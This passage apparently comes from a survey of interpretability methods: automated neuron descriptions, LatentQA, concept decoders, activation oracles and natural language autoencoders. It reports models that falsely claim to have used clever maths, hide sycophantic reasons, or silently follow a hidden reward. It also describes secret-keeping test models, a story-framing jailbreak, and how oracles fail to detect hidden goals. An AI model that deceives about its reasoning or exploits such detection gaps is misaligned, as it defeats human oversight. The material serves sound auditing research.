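| Embedding | Measures how similar the passage and the description are in meaning | $50 | 0.32 |

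Fuzzing and detection fail in different ways, so they work best together. A description that includes the right word but omits the context can score well on fuzzing and badly on detection, so the detection score should reveal the mistake about "stop".

Paulo and colleagues also found a trade-off in choosing which excerpts to give the describer. If it reads only the excerpts that activate a feature most strongly, it writes short, specific descriptions that work badly for weaker activations. If it reads excerpts from the whole range of activations, its descriptions cover more but can become too vague to be useful. In one of their randomly chosen examples, the describer described a feature as nouns that refer to "people, places, ideas, or concepts", which scored 0.68 on detection, where guessing would score about 0.5. Researchers had usually tested descriptions only on the strongest excerpts,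 so they would not have noticed this trade-off.

Whether a feature gets a description can depend on the choice of text, because some features rarely or never fire on a given sample. In an SAE with 131,000 features per layer, trained on Google's Gemma 2 9B, 15% of the features never fired in 10 million tokens of web text, and another 15% fired at most 200 times. With text closer to the SAE's training data, only 1% never fired.

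In these tests, SAE features scored much higher than neurons, even when the researchers counted only the most active neurons at each token. This seemed to confirm that neurons were a poor choice of unit. The strongest evidence against that view appeared in November 2026.

### Describers that run experiments

A describer that only reads excerpts can't test its descriptions. If a neuron seems to respond to French cities, for example, the describer can't try a Belgian one. OpenAI saw some benefit from adding such tests in 2023, when it had GPT-4 generate counterexamples and then revise its descriptions based on the neuron's activations.

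Later systems turned the describer into an agent that designs its own tests. MAIA, a 2024 system built partly at MIT, generates and edits images to find out what a unit in a vision model responds to. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar agent for SAE features in language models, which writes several rival explanations of a feature, designs experiments to test them, and revises them based on the results. *NeuronScope* (2026) handles neurons that respond to several unrelated things. It groups the excerpts that activate a neuron most strongly and describes each group separately.

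The most ambitious study of this kind is *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, in which Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers gave up on neurons too early. The study comes from Goodfire, which sells interpretability products and so has an interest in showing that its methods work. OpenAI has held talks about buying Goodfire or forming a partnership with it, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open *mixture-of-experts* model, which sends each token through only a few of its many MLPs, or experts.

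The first part of their three-part argument is that few neurons matter at any moment. When they ablated the weakest 92.2% of activations in the experts, the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%.

The second concerns what counts as a neuron doing one job. Earlier researchers checked whether the texts that activate a neuron look alike. Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier components drive the neuron and which later ones use its output, then grouped firings with similar connections. They call each group a *mode*. Most neurons have a single mode, or one that matters far more than the others. One neuron, for example, has a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes.

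Agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions, which the researchers tested by giving them to a judge model. The judge could distinguish passages that made a neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is impressive because a description based only on a coincidence in the excerpts would probably have failed. However, it tests only the extreme end of a neuron's range.

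The third test resembles OpenAI's stricter measure. The researchers ablated a neuron, which damaged the subject model's predictions, and then replaced the missing activations with ones the judge had simulated token by token from the description. This reversed 73% of the recoverable damage. For example, if ablation raised the loss by 10 units and at most 8 could be recovered, the simulated activations would recover nearly 6. A correlation can be high even when every predicted activation is too large, but here such an error would disturb the model, so the 73% is better evidence than a high simulator score.

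The 95% figure is weaker evidence because random text is easy to reject. A judge told only that the Colorado neuron had something to do with American states would reject almost all random passages, and would make mistakes mainly on passages about other states, such as Utah. Choi and colleagues had found that people who want to steer a model need to know which related contexts like these don't activate a neuron.

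The problem is worse for neurons that rarely fire. If a neuron fires on one passage in 1,000, and the judge is right 95% of the time both when the neuron fires and when it doesn't, then out of 1,000 passages the judge would correctly flag about one and wrongly flag about 50. Someone using the description to search ordinary text for the neuron's activity would mostly find false alarms.

### Strong activations and ordinary text

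Tigges and colleagues make their case mainly for strong activations, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, which leaves out the 94% in between. They argue that neurons have most of their influence at the extremes, and that the activations the model depends on most are also the easiest to describe. Removing weak activations has little effect, which supports their argument.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), an outside check of Goodfire's figure, points out that Goodfire left one expert, which processes every token, untouched. When that expert is counted, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together lowers the share to 12% for the same rise in loss. Most activations are still dispensable on average, so Goodfire's main point holds.

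Nick Cammarata, who now works at Goodfire, started the OpenAI project in 2023. Its method found about 1.7% of GPT-2's neurons interpretable. He now estimates that roughly 90% of the positive and negative sides of neurons in a newer model have one main function. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he explains that the estimate depends on how many weak activations one counts. He thinks these mostly add related material. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines.

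If that holds in general, a description of the strong activations will be incomplete but not badly misleading. But Choi and colleagues at Transluce sometimes found that a behaviour they wanted to explain depended on neurons whose activations were well below the top range, where their descriptions might not apply. An activation that has little effect on the average loss can still be important to the specific answer a researcher is investigating.

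*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reader's response to Goodfire's work, raises a broader concern. Researchers study a model's internals partly to predict what it will do in situations nobody has tried, so results on ordinary text may be of little use in the cases that matter most. It suggests running the same tests on gibberish, on patterns the model has to learn from the prompt, and on attempts to get around its safety training. OpenAI had given a similar warning about its own descriptions, which record a correlation between text and activity without explaining what produces it. Even a high-scoring description could therefore fail badly on unfamiliar text.

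### What happens after a neuron fires

Most of these descriptions cover what makes a unit fire but not what its firing does. OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. The model might use its output to capitalize the next word or to count sentences. "Fires on full stops" would be accurate and get the same simulator score in either case.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct pushes the model towards outputting "John". It does so when the model has to name either the password-cracking tool John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. These two prompts have almost nothing in common, so a person who looked only at the inputs might conclude that the neuron has two unrelated functions, but the output makes the connection obvious. Transluce's description of the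 neuron doesn't mention "John".

Cammarata reports the same kind of mistake with the *Titanic* neuron. Some of the texts that activate it seemed unrelated to its main function until he noticed that the next word was often "boat". The tool had used only the words that came before.

Paulo and colleagues tried to describe some features by their effects instead. They turned a feature up while the subject model wrote text, had a describer say what had changed, and measured how much more likely that description seemed to a scoring model after it read the altered text. With z for the description, the score is roughly

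average log p(z | altered text) − average log p(z | normal text).

One feature in Gemma 2 9B made the model use words related to reputation, although the texts that activated it had no simple pattern. More generally, features with low fuzzing scores tended to do slightly better on this measure. A low score from the usual loop may therefore mean that the description should have been based on the unit's effect on the output rather than on the texts that activate it.

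More troublingly, a description of when a neuron fires may not capture the neuron's effect. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) found that even GPT-4's most confident descriptions identified concepts on which the neurons had little or no causal effect. Goodfire's agents have an advantage here because they consider a neuron's later connections when sorting its firings into modes. But in all three main tests, the judge uses the description to work out when a neuron fires or how to make it fire, and never has to predict how the firing will change the subject model's output.

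Even a complete description of every unit and its effects would leave out how the units combine. Shone and Dunlap found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. The neurons involved mostly represent concepts related to the fact, which makes them easier to interpret, but a list of related concepts doesn't explain the answer. Suppose one neuron responds to France and another to requests for a capital city. The model might add the two signals, respond only when both are present, or have a strong enough signal from either neuron cancel the other. The labels fit all three possibilities. To find out which is true, a researcher has to vary both neurons at once, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has about 105 billion pairs of neurons.

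## Models that answer questions about activations

A neuron's label is the same for every text, so it is of limited help for finding out what a model is representing at one moment. Another kind of describer takes whole activations and a plain-language question as input and writes an answer. Nobody has to list the active units or work out how they combine, because the describer learns to do that from examples. This is closer to the assistant Steinhardt wants, but its answers are harder to trace to their source.

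### LatentQA

Researchers question an activation by writing a prompt with a placeholder token, such as "?", and replacing the placeholder's vector with the activation from the subject model. A copy of the subject model then continues the text as if the activation were part of the prompt. Early methods such as Patchscopes used the copy without further training, and they work badly. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) tested how well several describers could recover the gist of a short text from a single Llama-3.1 8B activation. Patchscopes scored 0.02 out of 1, while a trained describer called LatentQA scored 0.42.

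Nobody can look at 4,096 numbers and write down what they mean, so Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, created training data for such a describer by choosing what the subject model read. A language model wrote an instruction, such as "talk like a pirate", and questions and answers about how an assistant with that instruction would behave. The subject model then processed the instruction and an ordinary conversation. The describer received the resulting activations and a question such as "How will the assistant speak?", and learned to answer "like a pirate".

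In some examples, the researchers withheld the activations for the instruction. The describer received only the activations from the conversation that followed, which might be about something unrelated, such as dinner, and had to infer the pirate persona from them. The training set had 16,732 examples. The activations came from layer 15 of the subject model and entered the describer at its first layer.

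The trained describer could recover hidden instructions and pick out facts, such as a country's currency. Researchers could also use it to steer the subject model. They choose a question and a desired answer, for example that the assistant is unbiased, and calculate which small changes to the activations would make the describer more likely to give that answer. Applying those changes to the subject model pushes its behaviour in the same direction. When this works, the describer must have learned something about which activation directions affect behaviour, but its answers to other questions could still be wrong, and Pan and colleagues acknowledged that it might hallucinate.

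### Text inversion

Suppose the subject model reads a sentence about the United States, and the describer has to name the country's currency. The describer could detect that the subject model has retrieved "dollar", or it could recover the words "United States" from the activation and answer from its own general knowledge. Guessing the surrounding text and answering from the guess is called *text inversion*. Both methods give the correct answer, but a person who already has the text learns nothing new about the subject model from text inversion.

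In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested how much of LatentQA's success could come from recovering the prompt from the activations. They gave an ordinary copy of Llama the original text and the question, with no activations. It answered 64% of the factual questions correctly, the same as LatentQA. With another model, Ministral 8B, the copy given the text scored 68% and LatentQA scored 61%. The researchers then trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from the activations, and had Llama answer from the reconstruction. This also matched LatentQA on most of the tasks. Success on these tasks therefore doesn't show whether a describer is reading the subject model's knowledge or its prompt.

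Li and colleagues then tested whether LatentQA could recover facts that the subject model knew but the describer had never seen. They trained the subject model on biographies of invented people and gave it prompts that didn't state the facts. When the facts fitted the names, as when someone with a Spanish-sounding name came from Spain, LatentQA named the right country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, accuracy fell to 3%. With made-up countries, foods and sports, accuracy was zero on every question.

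They also reversed the roles, giving the invented facts to the describer but not to the subject model. The describer's answers still matched those facts up to 45% of the time. Some of those matches were probably chance, because each question had few possible answers, but the describer was evidently using its own knowledge.

The score of zero is a little harder to interpret because the fact may not have been in the activations. A model can store a fact without representing it in its activations as it processes someone's name, and these activations came from only the first 15 layers. In a similar dataset, even a probe trained with labels was right only about 25% of the time. Still, a describer should indicate when it can't find a fact, and this one guessed instead.

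### A describer with a bottleneck

Transluce's predictive concept decoder makes the describer work from a short list of concepts that a person can inspect. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) built it from an *encoder*, which produces the list for each activation, and a *decoder*, a modified copy of the subject model that receives only those lists.

The encoder has a dictionary of 32,768 directions in activation space. For an activation a, it computes

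a′ = W₂ · TopK(W₁a + b).

W₁a + b scores every concept in the dictionary. TopK keeps the 16 highest scores and sets the rest to zero, and W₂ maps the result to a vector the decoder can take as input. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so it can't tailor the concepts to a particular answer, and its list has to be useful for many questions.

Training starts with ordinary web text, so nobody has to label anything:

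1. Take a passage and cut it into three pieces of 16 tokens each: a prefix, a middle and a suffix.
2. Run the subject model on the prefix and the middle, and save its activations at the middle tokens.
3. Pass these through the encoder.
4. Have the decoder predict the suffix, one token at a time, from the encoded activations and the suffix tokens so far.

The encoder and decoder train together to minimize

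−Σₜ log p(sₜ | s₁, …, sₜ₋₁, a′),

where sₜ is the suffix token at position t and a′ now stands for all 16 encoded activations. If the decoder gives the real next token a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the loss. At a probability of 0.05 it adds 3.0. The decoder never sees the prefix or the middle as text, so it can do well only if the encoder passes on whatever the subject model had picked up from them. Afterwards, the researchers freeze the encoder and train the decoder to answer questions about what the subject model assumes about its user, such as whether the user is married.

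The bottleneck makes it possible to trace an answer back to particular concepts, but with 16 concepts at each of 16 tokens, there are up to 256 entries to read. The decoder receives these concepts as vectors, while a person reads labels written by Transluce's automatic pipeline for describing neurons, and a label can differ from what the decoder uses the vector to represent. In one example, the subject model had been told indirectly that its user was male, and the relevant concepts were labeled "the token 'Jeff'" and "the name 'Luis'", though neither name appears in the conversation. The decoder may have learned to interpret these concepts as "male", which a person could only guess from the labels.

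### Better predictions, but not always clearer concepts

Huang and colleagues trained versions on 18 million to 144 million tokens. At first, nearly a third of the concepts stopped being used during a 72-million-token run, so they added a loss term that nudges unused concepts towards current activations. This kept more than 90% of the concepts active.

With that fix, more data made the concepts easier to describe, as measured by a simulator score, and helped the dictionary cover more attributes of users. Both measures began to level off at around 100 million tokens. SAEs with 50 active features eventually overtook the new encoder, and allowing the encoder more concepts didn't help it much. SAEs trained to preserve the subject model's predictions instead of its activations also levelled off, so the likely cause of the levelling off is the prediction objective, which may be too easy to satisfy.

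The decoder's predictions improved steadily during training, but after a point a person reading the concepts gained little more, which is a problem for Steinhardt's argument. More data still helped the decoder answer questions through the bottleneck. On questions about the user's age and gender, which the researchers had left out of the question-answering data, it did worse than LatentQA after little pretraining but about as well after 36 million tokens. A decoder paired with a ready-made SAE did poorly, so training the encoder and decoder together matters.

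### Jailbreaks, hints and implanted concepts

Huang and colleagues tested the decoder on three kinds of odd behaviour. In the first, they used prompts that trick Llama-3.1 8B into giving dangerous instructions, and asked the decoder what the assistant was thinking about. One prompt asks the model to complete a story about a student who dreams of a lesson on a harmful topic, such as how to build a bomb. The decoder recognized the topic in 50% of these cases, while every other method, including asking the subject model itself, stayed below 30%. On a more convoluted jailbreak, removing the bottleneck more than tripled the decoder's success rate.

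In the second test, a user asked for something like the 9,973rd prime number and supplied the answer as a "top-secret shortcut". When the researchers later asked Llama whether it had used any shortcuts, it usually falsely claimed to have used clever mathematics. With the bottleneck removed, the decoder usually mentioned the shortcut, and LatentQA did almost as well. The decoder had little success with the bottleneck in place until it had been trained on 72 million tokens.

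Both results would be useful to someone checking a model, but neither rules out text inversion, because the bomb is in the story and the shortcut is in the user's message. One of LatentQA's answers quoted the number the user had supplied. A describer could pass both tests by recovering the prompt, without detecting what the subject model did with it.

The third test is stronger evidence because the text contained only "Hi." The researchers took 58 concepts, such as oceans and denim, and computed a direction for each by subtracting the activations on an unrelated paragraph from those on a paragraph about the concept. They added this direction to the subject model's activations and asked the decoder what the assistant was thinking about. The decoder named the concept much more often than LatentQA or the subject model, though its training included no altered activations. When the researchers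 compared only the dictionaries, however, an SAE yielded more directly relevant concepts than the new encoder.

Researchers can also use the bottleneck to check surprising answers. When Llama refuses a harmful request, it usually cites the user's safety. But the decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time when asked whether the assistant was more concerned about the user or itself. In 48 of the 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a label that included "legal or formal contexts". Huang and colleagues treat this as independent support, but the prompts were about crimes such as robbing a bank, so legal concepts could be active without causing the refusal.

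The decoder's explanation is better supported in a similar case. Llama often answers that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, and the decoder sometimes attributed this to "times and dates". In an earlier experiment on Llama, Transluce had found that suppressing neurons related to dates corrects the error.

### Activation oracles and the secret-keeping tests

In the same month, December 2025, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, took the opposite approach and left out the bottleneck. They wanted to know how far a describer like LatentQA would generalize if it trained on many kinds of question. They call the result an *activation oracle*. It receives an activation v at a placeholder token, where its own activation is h, and computes

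h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖.

The bars stand for a vector's length. If h has length 10 and v has length 200, v shrinks to length 10 before it is added. This lets an oracle take activations from different layers, or the difference between two activations, without any other adjustment.

The oracle was trained on about a million examples of three types. The first was Pan and colleagues' questions about instructions. The second was yes-or-no questions from seven existing datasets, such as whether a review is positive. In the third, about 60% of the total, the oracle predicted up to 20 tokens of text that came just before or after the activations. This type needs no labels, like the web text for the concept decoder. Training an oracle for an 8-billion-parameter model took ten hours on one high-end chip, so outside researchers could easily train their own.

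The main tests used models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. In *Taboo*, each of 20 models gives hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without using the word. Other models behave as if they know the user's gender but deny knowing it. A third kind follows coded instructions without revealing them. The oracle was given activations from prompts that didn't state the secret in plain words, and had to answer a direct question about it. It had never trained on activations from a secret-keeping model.

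The oracle named the Taboo word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals. On the coded instructions, it scored 59%, compared with 52%. On two of the three tests, it also matched or beat methods that only prompt the model. It did worse than them on the coded instructions, where a good prompt gets the model to reveal the hidden information. In a fourth test, the oracle read the difference between a model's activations before and after training on bad advice. This helped an auditing agent identify the subject of the advice about as well as an earlier method that needed tuning for each model.

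Varied training data helped. Karvonen and colleagues trained oracles on one, two or all three types of data, and the full mix gave the best result in ten of twelve combinations of model and test. Part of the gain came from having more examples, but when the researchers kept the total at 400,000, adding text prediction to the other two types still improved most scores. On their own version of the test with invented people, the open models' accuracy rose from about 5% without training to 14% with the full mix. Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%, but extra types of data made no clear difference to it.

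Taboo is a good test because text inversion can't solve it. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, point out that without activations the oracle's input would be the same for all 20 words, so it could be right at most one time in 20. All four oracles they tested did better. Similarly, in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a describer gave three different answers when three secret-keeping models read the same text.

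These oracles could often identify more than their free-text answers showed. When Torrielli and colleagues made them choose from the 20 possible words, the Qwen3.6-27B oracle's accuracy rose from 23% to 53%. In free text, it had often answered "secret" or nothing. An auditor looking for an unknown secret has no such list, but can ask the same question 20 times and see how often the answers agree. Asking an oracle how confident it is doesn't help; one of the four wrote "100" almost every time.

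The activations of secret-keeping models may still be unusually easy to interpret. Narrow training can shift a model's activations in the same direction on almost every prompt, so the shift resembles the implanted concepts in Transluce's test. Karvonen and colleagues mixed in ordinary chat data to reduce this effect, but they acknowledge that real training changes a model in more complicated ways.

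### Oracles on ordinary models

Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, tested oracles on models that had not been trained to hide anything. They used the oracles that Karvonen and colleagues had released for Alibaba's Qwen3 models, and asked them about the models' reasoning on maths, logic and physics problems. About half the answers were too general to check meaningfully, such as "The model is uncertain about its calculations". Specific answers were often confabulations, which sound plausible but are false. When the subject model was working out how to arrange plates around a table, the oracle answered that the model was considering arrangements of the letters in "BANANA". For a problem about ice cubes in a frying pan, the oracle gave an answer about eggs laid by hens.

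The researchers then designed tasks where text inversion wouldn't help. In the simplest, the subject model had to solve an arithmetic problem without writing any reasoning, and the oracle had to predict the answer. The oracle kept giving the same few numbers, mostly 10 and 12, when the true answers were as different as 138 and −8,369.

The sycophancy test used questions on which Qwen3 32B reliably changes its answer if the user hints at a preference. The model's written reasoning defends the new answer without mentioning the hint. The oracle had to distinguish this reasoning from reasoning written without a hint. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random sycophantic case above a random ordinary one, was 0.60 at best, where 0.5 is guessing. A probe reached 0.77, but it was tested on the same examples it was trained on, so the comparison is unfair to the oracle.

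To test the oracle on missing information, the researchers wrote 25 problems in two versions, one complete and one without a necessary fact, such as the length of a swimming pool. They gave the oracle the activations at 54 short, neutral phrases in the model's reasoning, such as "That means we only need to". In one condition, they inserted the phrase from the complete version into the reasoning on the incomplete one, so that the phrase was identical in both and only the context differed.

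| Problem | Phrase the oracle read | Oracle reported missing information |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Model's own | 59% |
| Incomplete | Model's own | 78% |
| Incomplete | Copied from the complete version | 57% |

The oracle gave the same verdict for identical phrases in 53 of 54 cases, and it correctly named the missing fact at most once. This is strong evidence that it was responding to the words. However, the activations at such a bland phrase may contain little trace of the model's confusion, in which case no describer could have succeeded.

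The oracle did somewhat better at explaining why a model was about to backtrack, meaning to stop and reconsider its reasoning. About 10% of its explanations for 2,300 such moments were correct and specific. Half of those remained after the researchers removed cases that a language model could solve from the preceding text. To test what the successes depended on, Jakkli and colleagues edited the earlier reasoning so that the model would backtrack for a different reason, but kept the tokens whose activations the oracle read the same. The oracle updated its explanation correctly in 8 of 15 cases, and in all eight the new explanation repeated a word from just before those tokens. For example, after an edit that made the model check only the last digit of 17 × 23, its explanation was uncertainty "beyond the last digit", but the preceding text already contained "units digit".

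The final case study shows that a describer can answer from its own knowledge instead of the activations. Qwen3 models have learned facts about topics censored in China, such as the Tiananmen Square massacre, but often give false answers about them. An oracle trained from Qwen3 has the same knowledge. When the researchers ran it without activations, it revealed the censorship at least as often as it had with them. Its training seems to have partly undone the model's tendency to hide these facts. Someone who saw only the answers given with activations could easily have credited them to the activations.

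Anthropic, whose researchers helped develop activation oracles, describes a subtler version of this problem. A subject model's activations might encode several clues that a user is Irish without encoding that conclusion. An oracle could infer it from the clues and wrongly report it as the subject model's belief, even though the clues are real and the user may well be Irish.

The oracles had some successes. When Jakkli and colleagues added a faint "pirate" direction to a model's activations, the model's reply looked normal, and a language model that read it found nothing odd, but the oracle, which was given the activations, mentioned "the mysteries of the sea". When given four possible reasons why a model had backtracked, the oracle also chose the right one 66% of the time, compared with 47% for a language model that was given only the same tokens, though this test had just 15 questions.

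### Better training, modest gains

In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) suspected that the training data caused much of the vagueness and hallucination. Pan and colleagues' questions often concern details of a long instruction that the activations may not retain, and an oracle trained on questions it can't answer learns to guess.

Their replacement uses the subject model's own reasoning. A language model splits a piece of this reasoning in two and writes a question about the second part. The question should be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. The researchers also fed the oracle activations from five neighbouring layers at once, inserted them more strongly, and had the oracle predict text that the subject model had written.

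To measure the effect, Bauer and colleagues built AObench, a set of 11 tests that includes Taboo, sycophancy and missing information. One test gives the oracle identical tokens from different contexts and checks whether its answers differ. On a scale where 0 is chance, the new questions alone raised the overall score from 0.244 to 0.310, and all the changes together raised it to 0.435. The oracle's answers became more specific, though its specificity score was still only 0.205. At first it also hallucinated more, because it made more claims that could be false. The later changes raised its score for avoiding hallucinations from 69% to 85%. Bauer and colleagues call the gains in ability marginal, but found the new oracle much more pleasant to use.

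They also think some of the earlier failures came from poor measurement. Oracles for Qwen models tend to answer "no" whatever the question. On a sycophancy task, the original oracle was right 50% of the time, but the probabilities it assigned to "yes" and "no" gave an AUC of 0.83, so they contained a good deal of information that its answers didn't show. But Jakkli and colleagues had already reported AUCs, so poor measurement explains their result only if they calculated those AUCs from the written answers.

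Giving the oracle more activations also helped. On a backtracking task, its average grade rose from 1.26 out of 5 with one token to 2.10 with 50, slightly above the grade of a model that read the whole text. On Taboo, keeping only the answers that at least eight of ten attempts agreed on raised accuracy from 47% to 94%, but discarded four-fifths of the cases.

Two findings in the paper are less encouraging. Oracles trained for specific tasks could match simple probes but never clearly beat them. Early in the project, the researchers also trained a model on the same objective but gave it the full text instead of the activations, and it did about as well as the oracle. They don't consider this strong evidence because they ran the experiment only once. If the result held up, people who already have a model's text would gain little by monitoring the model with an oracle, although an oracle could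 still help uncover secrets that training has put into the weights.

Zhao and colleagues use text inversion openly. They train one model to reconstruct the text from an activation, and have a second model answer questions from the reconstruction alone. If an answer is wrong, a person can check whether the reconstruction already contained the mistake. Their best version for Llama-3.1 8B scored 0.63 on the gist of a text and 0.62 on details, compared with 0.42 and 0.53 for LatentQA and 0.38 and 0.47 for an activation oracle. The same language model supplied the rewards in training and the grades in this test, which probably inflated the method's scores, and more than a third of the reconstructions were highly repetitive. The method is also designed to recover the subject model's input text, not the model's interpretation of it.

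### Training an oracle not to see

*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) reports that training an oracle on the model under suspicion made it worse at naming the secret word in Taboo models, which give hints about that word. An auditor might try this training because oracles struggle outside their training data. The paper compared three kinds of oracle. An oracle trained on the original model, before it had any secret, named the word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a model with a different secret named it 71% of the time, and those trained on a model with the same secret named it 35% of the time.

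None of the training questions were about the secret. The oracle probably learned to ignore the secret word because it was present in every activation the oracle saw, whatever the right answer was. A persistent hidden goal could have the same effect in a real audit. The effect was weaker for models trained to refuse outright, but oracles trained on the same secret still had no reliable advantage. Probes could still find the secret word in the activations of oracles that failed to name it.

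## Natural language autoencoders: translating activations into text and back

Someone who uses an activation oracle has to know what to ask, and the question itself can prompt a plausible guess. In May 2026 Anthropic introduced a method that describes activations without being asked a question. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe an activation in a few short passages and another to rebuild the activation from those passages alone. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the text must have carried information about it. The method's main weakness has turned out to be that false sentences can carry that information too.

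### The round trip

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is a pair of models, both made from copies of the subject model. The *verbalizer* receives a fixed prompt that asks it to explain a vector, with the activation in place of one token, and writes four or five snippets of text. The *reconstructor*, which is cut off after the layer that the activation came from, reads this text. A final learned step then converts the reconstructor's activation at the last token into an estimate of the original activation.

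Let h be the original activation, scaled to length 1, let z be the text, and let AR(z) be the rebuilt activation. Training tries to minimize the average of

‖h − AR(z)‖²,

which is the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction.

The two models have to learn from this loss in different ways. The reconstructor is trained by ordinary regression. It outputs numbers, so the researchers can calculate how a tiny change to any of its weights would affect the error, and adjust each weight to reduce it. The verbalizer outputs words, and a tiny change to its weights only makes some words slightly more or less likely, so the researchers can't calculate the adjustments by working back from the error through the text.

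The verbalizer therefore needs reinforcement learning, with −‖h − AR(z)‖² as its reward. For the open models, the researchers sampled several descriptions of each activation and compared their reconstruction errors. If three descriptions lead to errors of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, training makes the first more likely and the last less likely.

Both models also need a warm start before reinforcement learning. An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received a mid-layer activation in place of a word. In some early runs without a warm start, the text degenerated into gibberish even though reconstruction improved. For the warm start, the researchers cut off passages of text at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 list what a language model would be "thinking about" there. They trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce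 the activations from the summaries. During reinforcement learning, a penalty keeps the verbalizer's wording close to its wording after the warm start.

The descriptions are readable because of the warm start and the penalty; the loss itself doesn't favour readable text. Their style, and probably some of their content, comes from one model's guesses about what another might be thinking. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

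### How well the text preserves an activation

The researchers measure reconstruction by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average reconstruction error) / (average error from always guessing the mean activation).

For example, the activations (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a mean of (0.5, 0.5), and the squared distance from each to the mean is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. If the reconstructor returns (0.8, 0.3) for the first and (0.4, 0.9) for the second, the squared errors are 0.2² + 0.3² = 0.13 and 0.4² + 0.1² = 0.17, which average 0.15. The FVE is then 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

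After the warm start, the FVE was usually between 0.3 and 0.4. Full training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 for NLAs on Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. It grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each gain of the same size took much longer than the last. Anthropic also released NLAs for several open models, and *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* reports an FVE of 0.712 on held-out text in an independent rerun.

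FVE compares only vectors, so an FVE of 0.7 doesn't mean that 70% of the description is true. The researchers also tested what a reader could learn from the descriptions. Results improved during training, though sometimes only slightly. For example, the Opus 4.6 NLA went from 83% to 86% on one set of classification questions. The researchers acknowledge that a language model with the original text would probably do well on all these tests, so the tests can't rule out text inversion.

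### Why Claude answered in Russian

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one transcript, the user wrote entirely in English and mentioned vodka, and the model replied in Russian. The NLA's descriptions of activations before the word "vodka" already referred to Russian. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still replied in Russian.

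They then examined five transcripts, each with a switch to a different language, and counted how often the descriptions named a language. The descriptions named the language of the eventual reply well before the reply began, and rarely named other foreign languages. The model seemed to consistently represent the user's native language as something other than English. The researchers suspected that someone had translated prompts in the training data into English but left the responses in the original language. They later found training data like this.

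This strongly supports using NLAs to find hypotheses, because the faulty data exist whether or not the descriptions are accurate. It doesn't show that every sentence in the descriptions was true. The researchers read NLA output for recurring themes and try to confirm what they find by other methods.

In another case, Opus 4.6 was given an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and a code tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool and was relying on that earlier answer. An attribution graph, which is slower to produce, supported this explanation, with features for "ends with 91" active on the original problem.

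### Changing "rabbit" to "mouse"

The researchers also tested descriptions by editing them. They gave Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked it to complete the rhyming couplet. Its second line ended in "rabbit". The NLA's description already mentioned a rabbit at the line break, before the model had begun the second line.

The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, along with related words such as "carrots" to "cheese". They passed both versions through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other:

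Δ = AR(edited text) − AR(original text).

They then added this difference, scaled to a chosen strength, to the subject model's activation at the line break. When the strength was high enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". The edit worked only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". When the researchers instead replaced the whole activation with the edited reconstruction, Opus 4.6's rhyme didn't change.

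The experiment shows that the description referred to something with a causal effect on the rhyme. But a vector made from text full of the word "mouse" might make the model more likely to write "mouse" without changing any plan.

A second experiment partly deals with this. The system prompt contained a formula that rewards even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and used the difference in the same way. The model then became much more likely to give an odd number, and a random vector had less effect. The edit contained no instruction to choose an odd number, so this result is better evidence that the text captured something about the situation. But the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it reliably through Anthropic's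 public interface.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, interpret the result more cautiously, suggesting that adding the vector may be much like adding a sentence to the prompt saying that even numbers are penalized. If so, the result would show that the altered state affects the choice, but not whether that state is a belief, a memory of the instructions or a tendency towards a certain output.

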